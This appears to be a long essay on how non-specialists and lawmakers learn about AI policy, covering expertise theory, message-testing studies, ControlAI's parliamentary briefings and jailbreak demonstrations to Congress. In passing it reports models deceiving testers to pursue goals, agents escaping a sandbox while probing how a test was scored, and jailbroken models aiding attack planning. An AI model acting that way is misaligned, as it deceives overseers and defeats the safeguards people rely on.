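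One of those disputes was about who could join a drug trial. Many researchers preferred patients who were taking no other medicines, because this made the new drug's effects easier to identify. Activists objected that this was unfair to dying people. They also called it bad science, because desperate patients would lie to get in and the results might not apply to ordinary patients, who often take several drugs. Some statisticians agreed, and researchers loosened the entry rules for many later trials. Activists also became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee the development of AIDS drugs. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book in Issues in Science and Technology, the conflicts of this period fundamentally changed how the US Food and Drug Administration operates.

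Being patients gave AIDS activists a claim to be heard, but to win arguments about trial design they also needed to know how clinical trials work. They had unusual help in learning this. Epstein points out that gay communities already had strong organisations, members with money and political influence, and their own doctors and scientists. Warehouse workers who object to AI scheduling software would probably find it much harder to gain the technical knowledge they need.

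Courses in AI literacy do little to close that gap. *AI Literacy* (Lund and Teel, 2026) examines four frameworks for such courses, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four mainly train people to use AI carefully and check its output, and none seriously prepares them to take part in governing it. Lund and Teel suspect that this serves the institutions that write the courses, which they say are typically the ones that build AI. That explanation does not fit their own four examples very well, and employers and schools may simply want competent users.

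### Doing a science and discussing it

Collins and Evans (2002) worry in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that if farmers and patients count as experts, perhaps everyone does, leaving no reason to consult anyone in particular. They therefore reject the phrase "lay expertise". In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, a small group whose experience most of the public did not share.

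Collins and Evans call the ability to do a science "contributory expertise". In AI, that might mean training a model or designing a safety test. "Interactional expertise" is the ability to discuss a science competently with the people who do it, even without being able to do it oneself. American Scientist gives Collins himself as the prime example. After long study of physicists who search for gravitational waves, he could pass as an expert in conversation, although he could not do the experiments or the mathematics. An adviser to a legislative committee probably needs interactional expertise, for instance to notice when a company's answer is evasive. It comes from long contact with specialists, which a few hours with a chatbot cannot replace.

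The two sociologists also separate people's rights as experts from their rights as stakeholders. Experts have a special role in settling technical questions, but they have no more say than other citizens in what to do about the answers. Scientists have no special authority outside their own specialty. By that standard, a chemist who has never worked on AI joins the AI debate as a member of the public, and so does an engineer who trains language models if the question is whether an amateur could grow a virus.

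Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, published replies in 2003. Jasanoff objected that nobody can identify expertise apart from the courts, agencies and political cultures that recognise it. She also argued that the public takes part for reasons besides adding knowledge, such as holding experts to account. Wynne's main objection was that Collins and Evans take for granted what the issue is about. Someone has to decide that before anyone can say which experts are relevant, and specialists often do so without noticing.

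Wynne's objection applies to AI. "Is this model safe to release?" could mean whether the model helps people build weapons or whether lonely users become dependent on it, even though it sounds like a technical question. A company that tests only for the weapons risk has decided which danger matters. But once people agree to ask whether a watermark survives rewriting, somebody has to find out, and Collins and Evans are right that some people are much better able to do that than others.

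### What each feasibility question requires

Standing requires no technical knowledge for any of the four feasibility questions, because it comes from being affected by the decision. Knowledge matters when someone claims the authority to say what the facts are, and non-specialists need a little of it to use their standing well:

| Question | Who can best judge the facts | What a non-specialist needs to know | What remains a choice about values |
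|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI do now? | People who test models, with experts in the task | What the test measured, and when | Which dangers to test for, and how much evidence is enough |
| What will it do within the life of the law? | Nobody reliably | How to read a trend and extend it | Whether to prepare for the likely case or the worst one |
| Can anyone build the safeguard? | Engineers, with people who work where it will operate | What it costs, how often it fails and who has tried | How much cost and failure to accept |
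| Can anyone check compliance? | Inspectors and security specialists, with engineers | What an inspector would see and what a cheat could hide | How much intrusion and cheating to tolerate |

Non-specialists can most easily justify deferring to specialists on what a model can do now and whether a safeguard works, because specialists can run tests and show the results. Even there, an outsider can fairly ask who chose the tests. The case for deference is weakest for forecasts, since individual experts have not reliably done better than a simple trend line. For checking compliance, the most useful specialists may come from outside AI, in fields such as financial auditing or arms control, where inspectors have long dealt with people who want to hide something.

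## What plain explanations, stories and comparisons achieve

Few people will read a technical report before forming a view on AI policy. They are more likely to hear a slogan, a story about one victim, or a comparison with something familiar, such as a drug trial. Researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of words, story or comparison through which someone presents an issue.

A framing can win attention, change opinions or improve understanding, and each result needs its own test:

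| Result | How to test for it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Count who clicks, reads or turns up | Whether they agreed or learned anything |
| Changed opinion | Show different messages to random groups and compare their views | Whether the new view has better reasons behind it |
| Better understanding | Ask people to apply the explanation to a case it did not mention | Whether they will care or act |

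Someone might read a story about a wrongful arrest, decide that police should not use facial recognition, and still not know how often the software picks the wrong face. Knowledge and opinion can also have different sources. In a German survey from June 2023, awareness of the EU's planned AI rules depended mostly on whether people looked for information (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*). Support for legal requirements depended more on their politics and on whether they thought the EU's plans were adequate.

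### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested ways of presenting AI policy to lawmakers in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Working with a think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the controls only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of the three kinds had a version about technological competition and a version about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

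The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

Both percentages are relative increases, so 34% does not mean that a third of the offices responded. Schiff and Schiff's summaries of the experiment do not give the click rates behind the percentages. The same increases could describe very different numbers of offices, as these invented control rates show:

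| If this share engaged with the control emails | Expert information | Story | Extra offices per 1,000 from a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 68 |

At any of these rates, the gap between stories and expert information could easily be due to chance, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories did as well as expert information. Part of the increase over the control may be because a page about AI is more interesting to click on than a think tank's website.

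The experiment did not measure understanding, and a click may have come from an aide who closed the page after five seconds. An office that read about Williams's arrest would have learned that facial recognition can fail, but one case cannot show how often it does.

Schiff and Schiff wrote for the London School of Economics that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, although those with less probably need the information most. Emails about ethics worked equally well with both parties, but that may have changed since 2021. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators for *How new issues become polarized*, which examines whether AI policy is losing its early bipartisan character.

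Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, recipients clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject.

Changing a legislator's position is harder than getting a legislator to click on a link. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The experiments found no evidence that the lobbyists' policy expertise changed legislators' public positions, but the same expertise did have an influence when a legislative staffer provided it. If this also holds for AI policy, an ordinary explanation from a staffer may achieve more than an excellent one from a campaigner.

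### Messages that change public opinion

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used a dial to rate scripts about AI risk as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures.

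The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction and calling AI dehumanising instead of saying it makes people dumber. So nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. The result is still believable, because an event that has happened is better evidence than a prediction by someone who sells the product.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a more controlled test with 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI, either with human-like wording ("how they think") or without it ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to their views on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the last was inconclusive. Critics of human-like language have often assumed a larger effect. However, people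 who encounter such language every day might respond differently.

Another 97 participants rated AI's effect on society less favourably after reading articles about its dangers. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Participants' confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That second result is weaker than it looks, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and everyone answered the two sets in the same order, so some of the fall may have come from the questions.

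Live events can also change opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But there was no comparison group, and an audience with a median starting estimate of 50% is not typical. People may have learned something or just gone along with a persuasive speaker.

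King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, this experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information could shift those views significantly. This gives the deficit model some support, though it does not show that information ends disagreement.

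### Support for rules hardly needs a message

Support for AI rules is already high and seems fairly insensitive to wording. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute favours regulation, but it posed most of its policy questions as a choice between two options, each paired with the strongest objection to it, and framed several in more than one way. Voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever they were an option.

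Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then choose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI. The features of each proposal varied at random, which let the researchers measure the effect of each one. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation (about 56% against 44%). This effect was around four times as large as that of government over company control, or international over national rules. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China, where it fell just short.

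In the first round of dial tests, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a better message may change which dangers people believe in but have little effect on which rules they want.

Campaigners for AI rules have more trouble getting people's attention than getting their agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers blame the failure of extinction warnings partly on people's reluctance to think about death and partly on the difficulty of picturing exponential growth. Their web search data fit the idea that concrete stories work better, since searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

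### Almost nobody tests comprehension

Message tests usually measure only opinions. For example, *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,004 UK adults of which arguments about AI shift attitudes.

Hou and colleagues gave their participants a reading quiz, but used it only to exclude anyone with fewer than seven of nine answers right. The exclusions still allow a rough comparison. Of the 200 people who read about language models in human-like terms, 25 failed, compared with 38 of the 200 who read the version without such terms. For articles about recommendation systems, the numbers were 9 and 10. The difference for language models could be chance, but it raises the possibility that wording critics call misleading is also easier to follow. A quiz taken straight after reading also tests memory of the text more than the ability to use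 it.

### "AI is grown, not built"

*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness changed people's behaviour without their noticing. Campaigners use the metaphor "AI is grown, not built" with lawmakers. García Martínez recommends it because parliamentarians must be able to explain an issue in their own words after the meeting.

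The slogan is right about the most important point, that a language model's behaviour comes from training. It contradicts the belief, held by a third of the American adults in the Searchlight survey, that programmers set rules for the chatbot's writing.

But people also know other things about growing, and some of them are false of AI:

| Can a company… | What "grown" suggests | What is true |
|---|---|---|
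| delete the code that makes a model lie? | No | No, because no such code exists |
| predict everything a model will do? | No | No, and testing reveals only part of it |
| choose what a model learns from? | Only partly, as with soil and weather | Yes, though nobody can read all of the data |
| block certain requests? | Probably not | Often, with filters that engineers build in the ordinary way |
| stop a model from changing after release? | No, since living things keep growing | Usually, because the weights stay the same until someone retrains it |

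A company can still be blamed for a model that it grew rather than designed, just as a breeder who sells a dangerous dog cannot defend himself by saying that he did not design it.

In a longer explanation, García Martínez adds that inspecting a neural network offers little insight into how it works, and quotes Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of it. The figure is memorable, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Researchers have located where models store certain facts, so "poorly understood" is a safer description than "black box".

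A more accurate version would be "developers train the model and build the product around it". It is duller, but a legislator can learn from it that some faults need research and others need only ordinary engineering.

### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

Another common framing compares AI with industries that have to demonstrate safety before they sell anything. García Martínez sets it out as an argument:

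1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. Those sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. So AI should have to meet strict safety standards too.

She notes that a critic can dispute either premise, by denying that AI is similar enough or by arguing that the existing standards are excessive. The first premise is too broad, because "AI" includes film recommendations. It is much stronger for frontier models that can help someone attack a bank.

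The second premise is true, but the standards are less absolute than they sound. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse. Certification can also fail. US regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and two crashes then killed 346 people. AI companies already run most of the tests on their own systems, so the aircraft comparison is partly a warning about letting companies check their own products.

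The hardest objection is that AI evaluators have no accepted test that shows a frontier model to be safe overall, whereas a bridge engineer can show that a design holds several times the maximum expected load. Evaluators can test only for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists the evaluation of AI systems, safety assessment and verification among the subjects that need research.

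Without an accepted test, "prove it is safe first" could mean several different laws:

| Meaning | Effect on a new frontier model |
|---|---|
| Prove that it will never cause serious harm | A ban, since nobody can prove this |
| Pass the best tests available | Release is possible, but the tests may miss something |
| Convince a regulator that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk | The regulator decides, and needs specialists and access to the model |

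Supporters of the comparison can reply that the lack of tests is a reason to wait. If engineers could not calculate whether a bridge would stand, nobody would let them open it to traffic. This position is consistent, but its supporters should say openly that it amounts to a pause on frontier models.

The history of drug regulation also weakens the objection that a law has to wait for good tests. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The streptomycin study often called the first modern randomised trial came out ten years later. A legal duty can therefore come before the best methods of meeting it and may encourage people to develop them, though regulators have to decide on weaker evidence until then.

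### Framings that settle a feasibility question

A framing misleads when it presents a disputed feasibility claim as settled and leads the audience to argue about something else. The word "guardrails" is a mild example. A guardrail on a mountain road is a cheap, standard part, so if one is missing, someone was careless or stingy. People who hear that AI companies refuse to install guardrails will naturally ask how to force them. That question makes sense if the safeguard is a filter that already works, but not if it still depends on alignment research. "The genie is out of the bottle" misleads in the opposite direction because it makes control sound impossible. The phrase is roughly true of a model that people have downloaded, but false of one that runs only on its developer's servers.

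Poll questions can also hide disagreement about what a law would do. García Martínez cites a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Some of those people may have imagined a routine inspection, like the annual test for cars, while others may have believed that no AI system could pass and welcomed that. A minister could not tell from the 87% figure which of these laws people wanted.

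True stories can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid cases lead people to think a harm is more common than it may be, yet they still recommend using such cases to raise attention, however common the harm is. This may be effective campaigning, but it puts attention ahead of understanding. The Hugging Face story could mislead in a different way. Engagious summarises it as a model "escaping" its sandbox, which may suggest a machine that wanted freedom, whereas METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That explanation is less dramatic but more useful to a regulator, because it points to how developers train and test agents.

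### Checks before using a framing

Someone who wants to inform people as well as persuade them can ask a few questions about a slogan or story before using it:

- Would a specialist who opposes the policy accept the factual part?
- What does the comparison assume that engineers can do, and has anyone done it?
- Where does the comparison stop working, and is there time to say so?
- How common is the event in the story, or does nobody know?
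- Is the claim about current models, and when did someone last check it?

The sentence "AI companies should have to prove their products safe, as drug companies do" fails the second question. An honest version might be: "Drug companies have to show a regulator their trial results before they sell a drug. Nobody has agreed on tests that would show a frontier model is safe, so a similar rule for AI would mean waiting for such tests or relying on incomplete ones." Supporters can still defend the rule in that form, and opponents can no longer say that the comparison hides the difficulty.

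The honest version is also more than three times as long, and García Martínez warns that lawmakers will be reluctant to speak about a message they cannot easily repeat. A campaign could test whether people remember the extra sentence before using the message in meetings, and organisers of citizens' panels could do the same with their evidence packs. They would give each version to a random half of a group and a week later ask questions that neither version answered directly, such as whether a company could comply with a particular rule today. About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers.

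## Briefings and demonstrations for lawmakers

A briefing is a prepared meeting in which someone teaches a policymaker about an issue. It leaves more room for explanation than a slogan or an email, and the policymaker can ask questions, such as what a word means. Campaigners, universities and AI companies all brief lawmakers on AI. ControlAI's briefings are the best documented, though most of the documentation comes from ControlAI itself and people who work with it.

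### Inside a ControlAI meeting

ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It started briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then began emailing people without an introduction. More accepted than she expected. She kept writing to those who did not reply, and she says nobody was angry and some thanked her. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

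The briefing takes about 45 minutes. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will ask "How so?" and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she shows lawmakers the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she asks what worried the signatories, which leads into how developers make AI.

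Listeners who cannot check the technical argument can reasonably give weight to these names. But a list of signatories shows only that some prominent specialists are worried, and leaves out everyone who disagreed. Some parliamentarians suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. That is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

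She builds the explanation from what the listener already knows, replacing words such as "AGI" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. She would not mention scheming, for example, before explaining how AI systems work. An explanation of how people might lose control of AI could go like this:

1. Developers train a language model instead of programming its behaviour.
2. In tests by Apollo Research in 2024, some models deceived people in order to pursue a goal.
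3. More capable models may do this in ways that people cannot detect or stop.

The first two steps describe things people have done or observed, but the third is a forecast. A listener who has followed each step may not notice the change, so a careful briefer would point it out.

Parliamentarians and their staff welcomed the chance to ask what they called "silly questions". This may be one of the main advantages of a private meeting, since few politicians want to ask in a televised hearing what a language model is. Questions also let the briefer find and correct misconceptions.

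Finally, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support a public statement, which García Martínez quotes in full. It has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

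One parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has tried to mention practical next steps earlier. Supporters have introduced her to colleagues, and some have raised the subject in debates and committees. She also holds follow-up meetings to advise on particular initiatives.

### How one in three became more than 100

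By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. Of the sample, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% of the House of Lords, and 22% of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

In May 2025, after briefing just over 70 parliamentarians, she reported that one in three had supported the campaign. A third of 126 is 42, but the campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026.

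This is partly because the rate rose, to about one in two according to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, and partly because some people signed without a briefing. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a more detailed account by lgonza, reports 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. Its success rate of 48.5% excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If all 160 meetings were first briefings of people who had not yet signed, that rate would produce about 78 supporters, and the other 47 or so would have signed in some other way. Emails from constituents probably account for five to ten of them, and others may have followed colleagues. García Martínez says that support began to spread from one parliamentarian to another once the campaign had 40 or 50 names.

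On the same assumption, the first 70 meetings produced about 23 supporters and the next 90 produced about 55, or roughly 60%. García Martínez may have become better at briefing, but later listeners were also more likely to be referred by a friendly colleague, could see who had already signed, and had read another year of news about AI. Some early listeners probably also signed months after their meeting, which would make the later meetings look more successful than they were.

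### Was this fast?

To judge whether 125 supporters in 16 months is impressive, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of them make the most useful comparison:

| Campaign | What politicians supported | Politicians recruited per year | Per full-time parliamentary campaigner per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | A statement on superintelligence | 94 | 31 |
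| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (from 2005) | A motion for a climate law | 118 | 6–12 |

The ranges in the last column are rough calculations from lgonza's estimates of staff numbers. The other five campaigns were slower, or recruited councillors or voters.

ControlAI does well in the table, but lgonza's conclusion that it recruited more politicians per campaigner than Zero Hour depends on whether Zero Hour had one such campaigner or two. ControlAI's 94 supporters include members of the devolved legislatures, and about 46 were members of the House of Commons. That is 35 MPs a year, about the same as Zero Hour's rate, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 a year.

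But those campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. ControlAI was asking politicians to support an unfamiliar and rather alarming claim.

The comparison has other limits, most of which lgonza acknowledges. All eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, and they asked for different things, from signing a parliamentary motion, which carries almost no risk for a politician, to backing a controversial law, which can damage a career. Nobody knows how many of the 125 would have reached the same view without ControlAI. The comparison is also only partly independent, because members of Torchbearer Community wrote it and ControlAI commented on the draft. Torchbearer Community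 works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff helped to found it.

### What signing the statement shows

When García Martínez first showed the campaign's statement to several staffers and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have now signed it.

The signatures are much weaker evidence that the signers understand AI. The signers had agreed to a meeting or come to the campaign themselves, so they were probably more interested or more worried than their colleagues. Those who had a briefing heard one side, usually from two members of ControlAI's team. Nobody tested what they knew before or afterwards. A lawmaker might have signed because they followed the argument, because the list of scientists impressed them, or because they trusted a colleague who had signed.

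Signing the statement also requires little technical knowledge. Its first part reports that those people issued that warning, which is true whatever the risk turns out to be. Its last part does not specify what the regulation should require, so a signer needs no opinion on whether engineers can build a particular safeguard or inspectors can check it.

Supporters may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean both recognising superintelligence as a threat and investing heavily in Britain's own AI capabilities (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, 2026). Another supporter might want less AI development everywhere.

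ControlAI now argues for a ban, and its argument depends on a claim about feasibility. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Nobody knows how to develop it safely and controllably today, but specialists disagree about whether people could learn how. A parliamentarian who leaves the meeting thinking this question is settled has adopted ControlAI's position on a disputed question.

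A critic who commented on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, counted about 35 MPs, or 5% of the House of Commons, among ControlAI's 112 supporters at the time. The critic searched online for five of them and found that Ben Lake had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or only material on issues such as fake sexual images and data centres. Five is a tiny sample, and an online search would miss private work, but the check was sensible.

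Supporters' later actions are better evidence of commitment. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March the MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI models to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

By September Sobel was proposing to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers had written to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support a ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter shows more commitment than the earlier statement, because a ban is a much bigger request than unspecified regulation. The briefings were probably one cause among several, since the letter also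 followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in the US.

### ControlAI's case for combining teaching with advocacy

The strategy's originator divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In this view, persuasion is the easiest part because people already care about staying alive. Most lawmakers have not heard about the risk, and once they have, they need something specific to do. This is close to the deficit model, with a request for action added.

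Another commenter objected that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that lawmakers have to accept the underlying argument before they will pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. The government's refusal in September is consistent with that objection, although governments reject proposals for many reasons.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that providing information without proposing a policy leaves the hardest part to others. If an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the company can ignore the report unless a law specifies what must happen next. The campaign also criticises people who worry about extinction in private but play it down in front of the public and governments. It prefers to state its beliefs and goal openly, so that democratic institutions can decide and anyone can copy the method.

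Public signatures also make it less risky for other politicians to speak, because they show that a colleague takes the issue seriously. ControlAI competes for attention with a much larger industry. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The count covers only meetings with ministers, whom companies mostly target, while ControlAI's campaign mostly targets ordinary members of Parliament.

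When briefers are open about their goal, listeners can allow for bias. But a briefer who wants a signature has little reason to keep explaining once the listener agrees, or to raise the best objection. A parliamentarian who asks whether inspectors could enforce a ban should get a full answer, even if it makes them less likely to sign. García Martínez tells advocates to admit what they don't know, say how certain they are, and never change the message to suit a political party. If advocates follow this advice, listeners will hear fewer false statements, but they will still hear only one side.

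### Meetings with less of a request

An earlier series of meetings in Washington was more open-ended. In May and June 2023, Akash, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, met congressional staff 50 to 70 times. Akash and hath write in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that Akash usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions. Many did, and their questions included what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier models.

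Staff were less sceptical than Akash had expected. Many found it believable that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried. But most did not plan to work on it, because they had perhaps 100 other priorities. About 10% of the offices were considering legislation. Akash could name only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help pass a law.

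This supports ControlAI's view that getting people to act is harder than getting them to care. Staff often asked for a draft bill, which Akash did not have and later wished for. Akash usually listed loss of control among several dangers and came to think it deserved more emphasis. Both lessons favor ControlAI's current approach, but they come from one person's impressions of meetings with polite people.

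In summer 2023, 28 congressional staff attended a three-day workshop at Stanford University, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). The workshop was roughly 30 times as long as a ControlAI briefing. Three days might be enough to learn how developers test a model and why the results can mislead, but few legislators can be away that long.

University researchers also brief lawmakers on their own findings. In July 2026, Oxford researchers told British MPs that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, as reported in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A House of Commons committee published similar conclusions the next day. The briefing is unlikely to have prompted those conclusions, because a committee report takes longer than a day to write. The researchers may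 have influenced the committee earlier, or both may have been looking at the same events.

### What companies show behind closed doors

AI companies can brief lawmakers on models that nobody else has been able to test. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the companies discussed their new models for finding and exploiting security flaws, and what these models could mean for organisations that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with congressional committees that week.

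These meetings can give a committee time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Secrecy is sensible if the details would help attackers, but it prevents independent specialists from checking what the companies said. The April briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models, and the two companies stand to gain if the government acts on that issue.

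Committees could still ask a government testing institute to check the companies' claims, either by attending or by reviewing the same results separately. Both companies were working with federal agencies to give them access to the models, so some officials would soon be able to check the claims themselves.

### Demonstrations

At a separate briefing that month, members of the committee watched a demonstration that showed, in general terms, how "jailbroken" models, with their safeguards bypassed, could help a person plan a violent attack. Representative August Pfluger called the demonstration "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. Representative Andy Ogles said that much of what they had seen was easy to obtain and that Congress was "light years behind".

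A demonstration is a good way to correct someone who thinks AI cannot do something, because one example is enough to prove them wrong. It can also show that a safeguard has failed. It is much less useful for judging how large a risk is, because viewers do not see how many attempts the presenter made beforehand. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts, the presenter can show only that success, and it will look the same to the audience as a demonstration of a model that succeeds every time.

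The members' fear may have been justified, but to decide on a rule they would also need answers to some less dramatic questions:

- How often does this work, and how much skill does it take?
- Could the person have found the same help without AI?
- Would a specialist consider the model's answer accurate?
- Does the newest version of the safeguard stop it, and how many harmless requests does it block?

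A presenter could answer several of these during the demonstration. An audience member could pick at random from a set of prepared tasks, and the presenter could run each one on both an ordinary model and the jailbroken one, so that the audience would see failures as well as successes. For dangerous subjects, the presenter could demonstrate a harmless task of similar difficulty and show results from the dangerous tasks only as numbers.

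### Simulation exercises

In a policy simulation, participants play the roles of governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems during an imagined crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Cambridge helped create, teams compete and cooperate over several simulated years of AI development. Players must make decisions with little time and incomplete information, an experience that a lecture cannot reproduce. For example, a minister might discover that nobody in the room knows who has authority to order a shutdown.

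The people who run a crisis simulation decide how fast AI improves and whether a safeguard works. If they assume that alignment is nearly impossible, a race will usually end in disaster, and players may remember this as something they learned about AI. Playing the same crisis twice with different assumptions would help. If players choose the same policy both times, it is probably a good policy under uncertainty, and if they don't, they have learned which technical question matters most to the decision. There is little published evidence on whether simulations change what lawmakers know or do about AI.

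### Do officials act on what they learn?

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments, on policies unrelated to AI, with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They sensibly gave more weight to larger studies but did not distinguish between studies in rich and poor countries.

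The second experiment measured what officials did. The researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session at a national convention. Those who attended heard that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and received a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that attending made a municipality 33% more likely to be using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Hjort and colleagues put the increase at 10 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a rise from about 30% to 40%.

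That is a large effect for one short session, and because mayors were invited at random, it is unlikely that those who attended were just keener to begin with. But reminder letters are cheap, researchers had already shown that they work, and a mayor can introduce them without parliamentary approval. None of this is true of a ban on superintelligence. The study is good evidence that officials will act on clear information about a simple policy within their power, but much weaker evidence that a single AI briefing would change national law.

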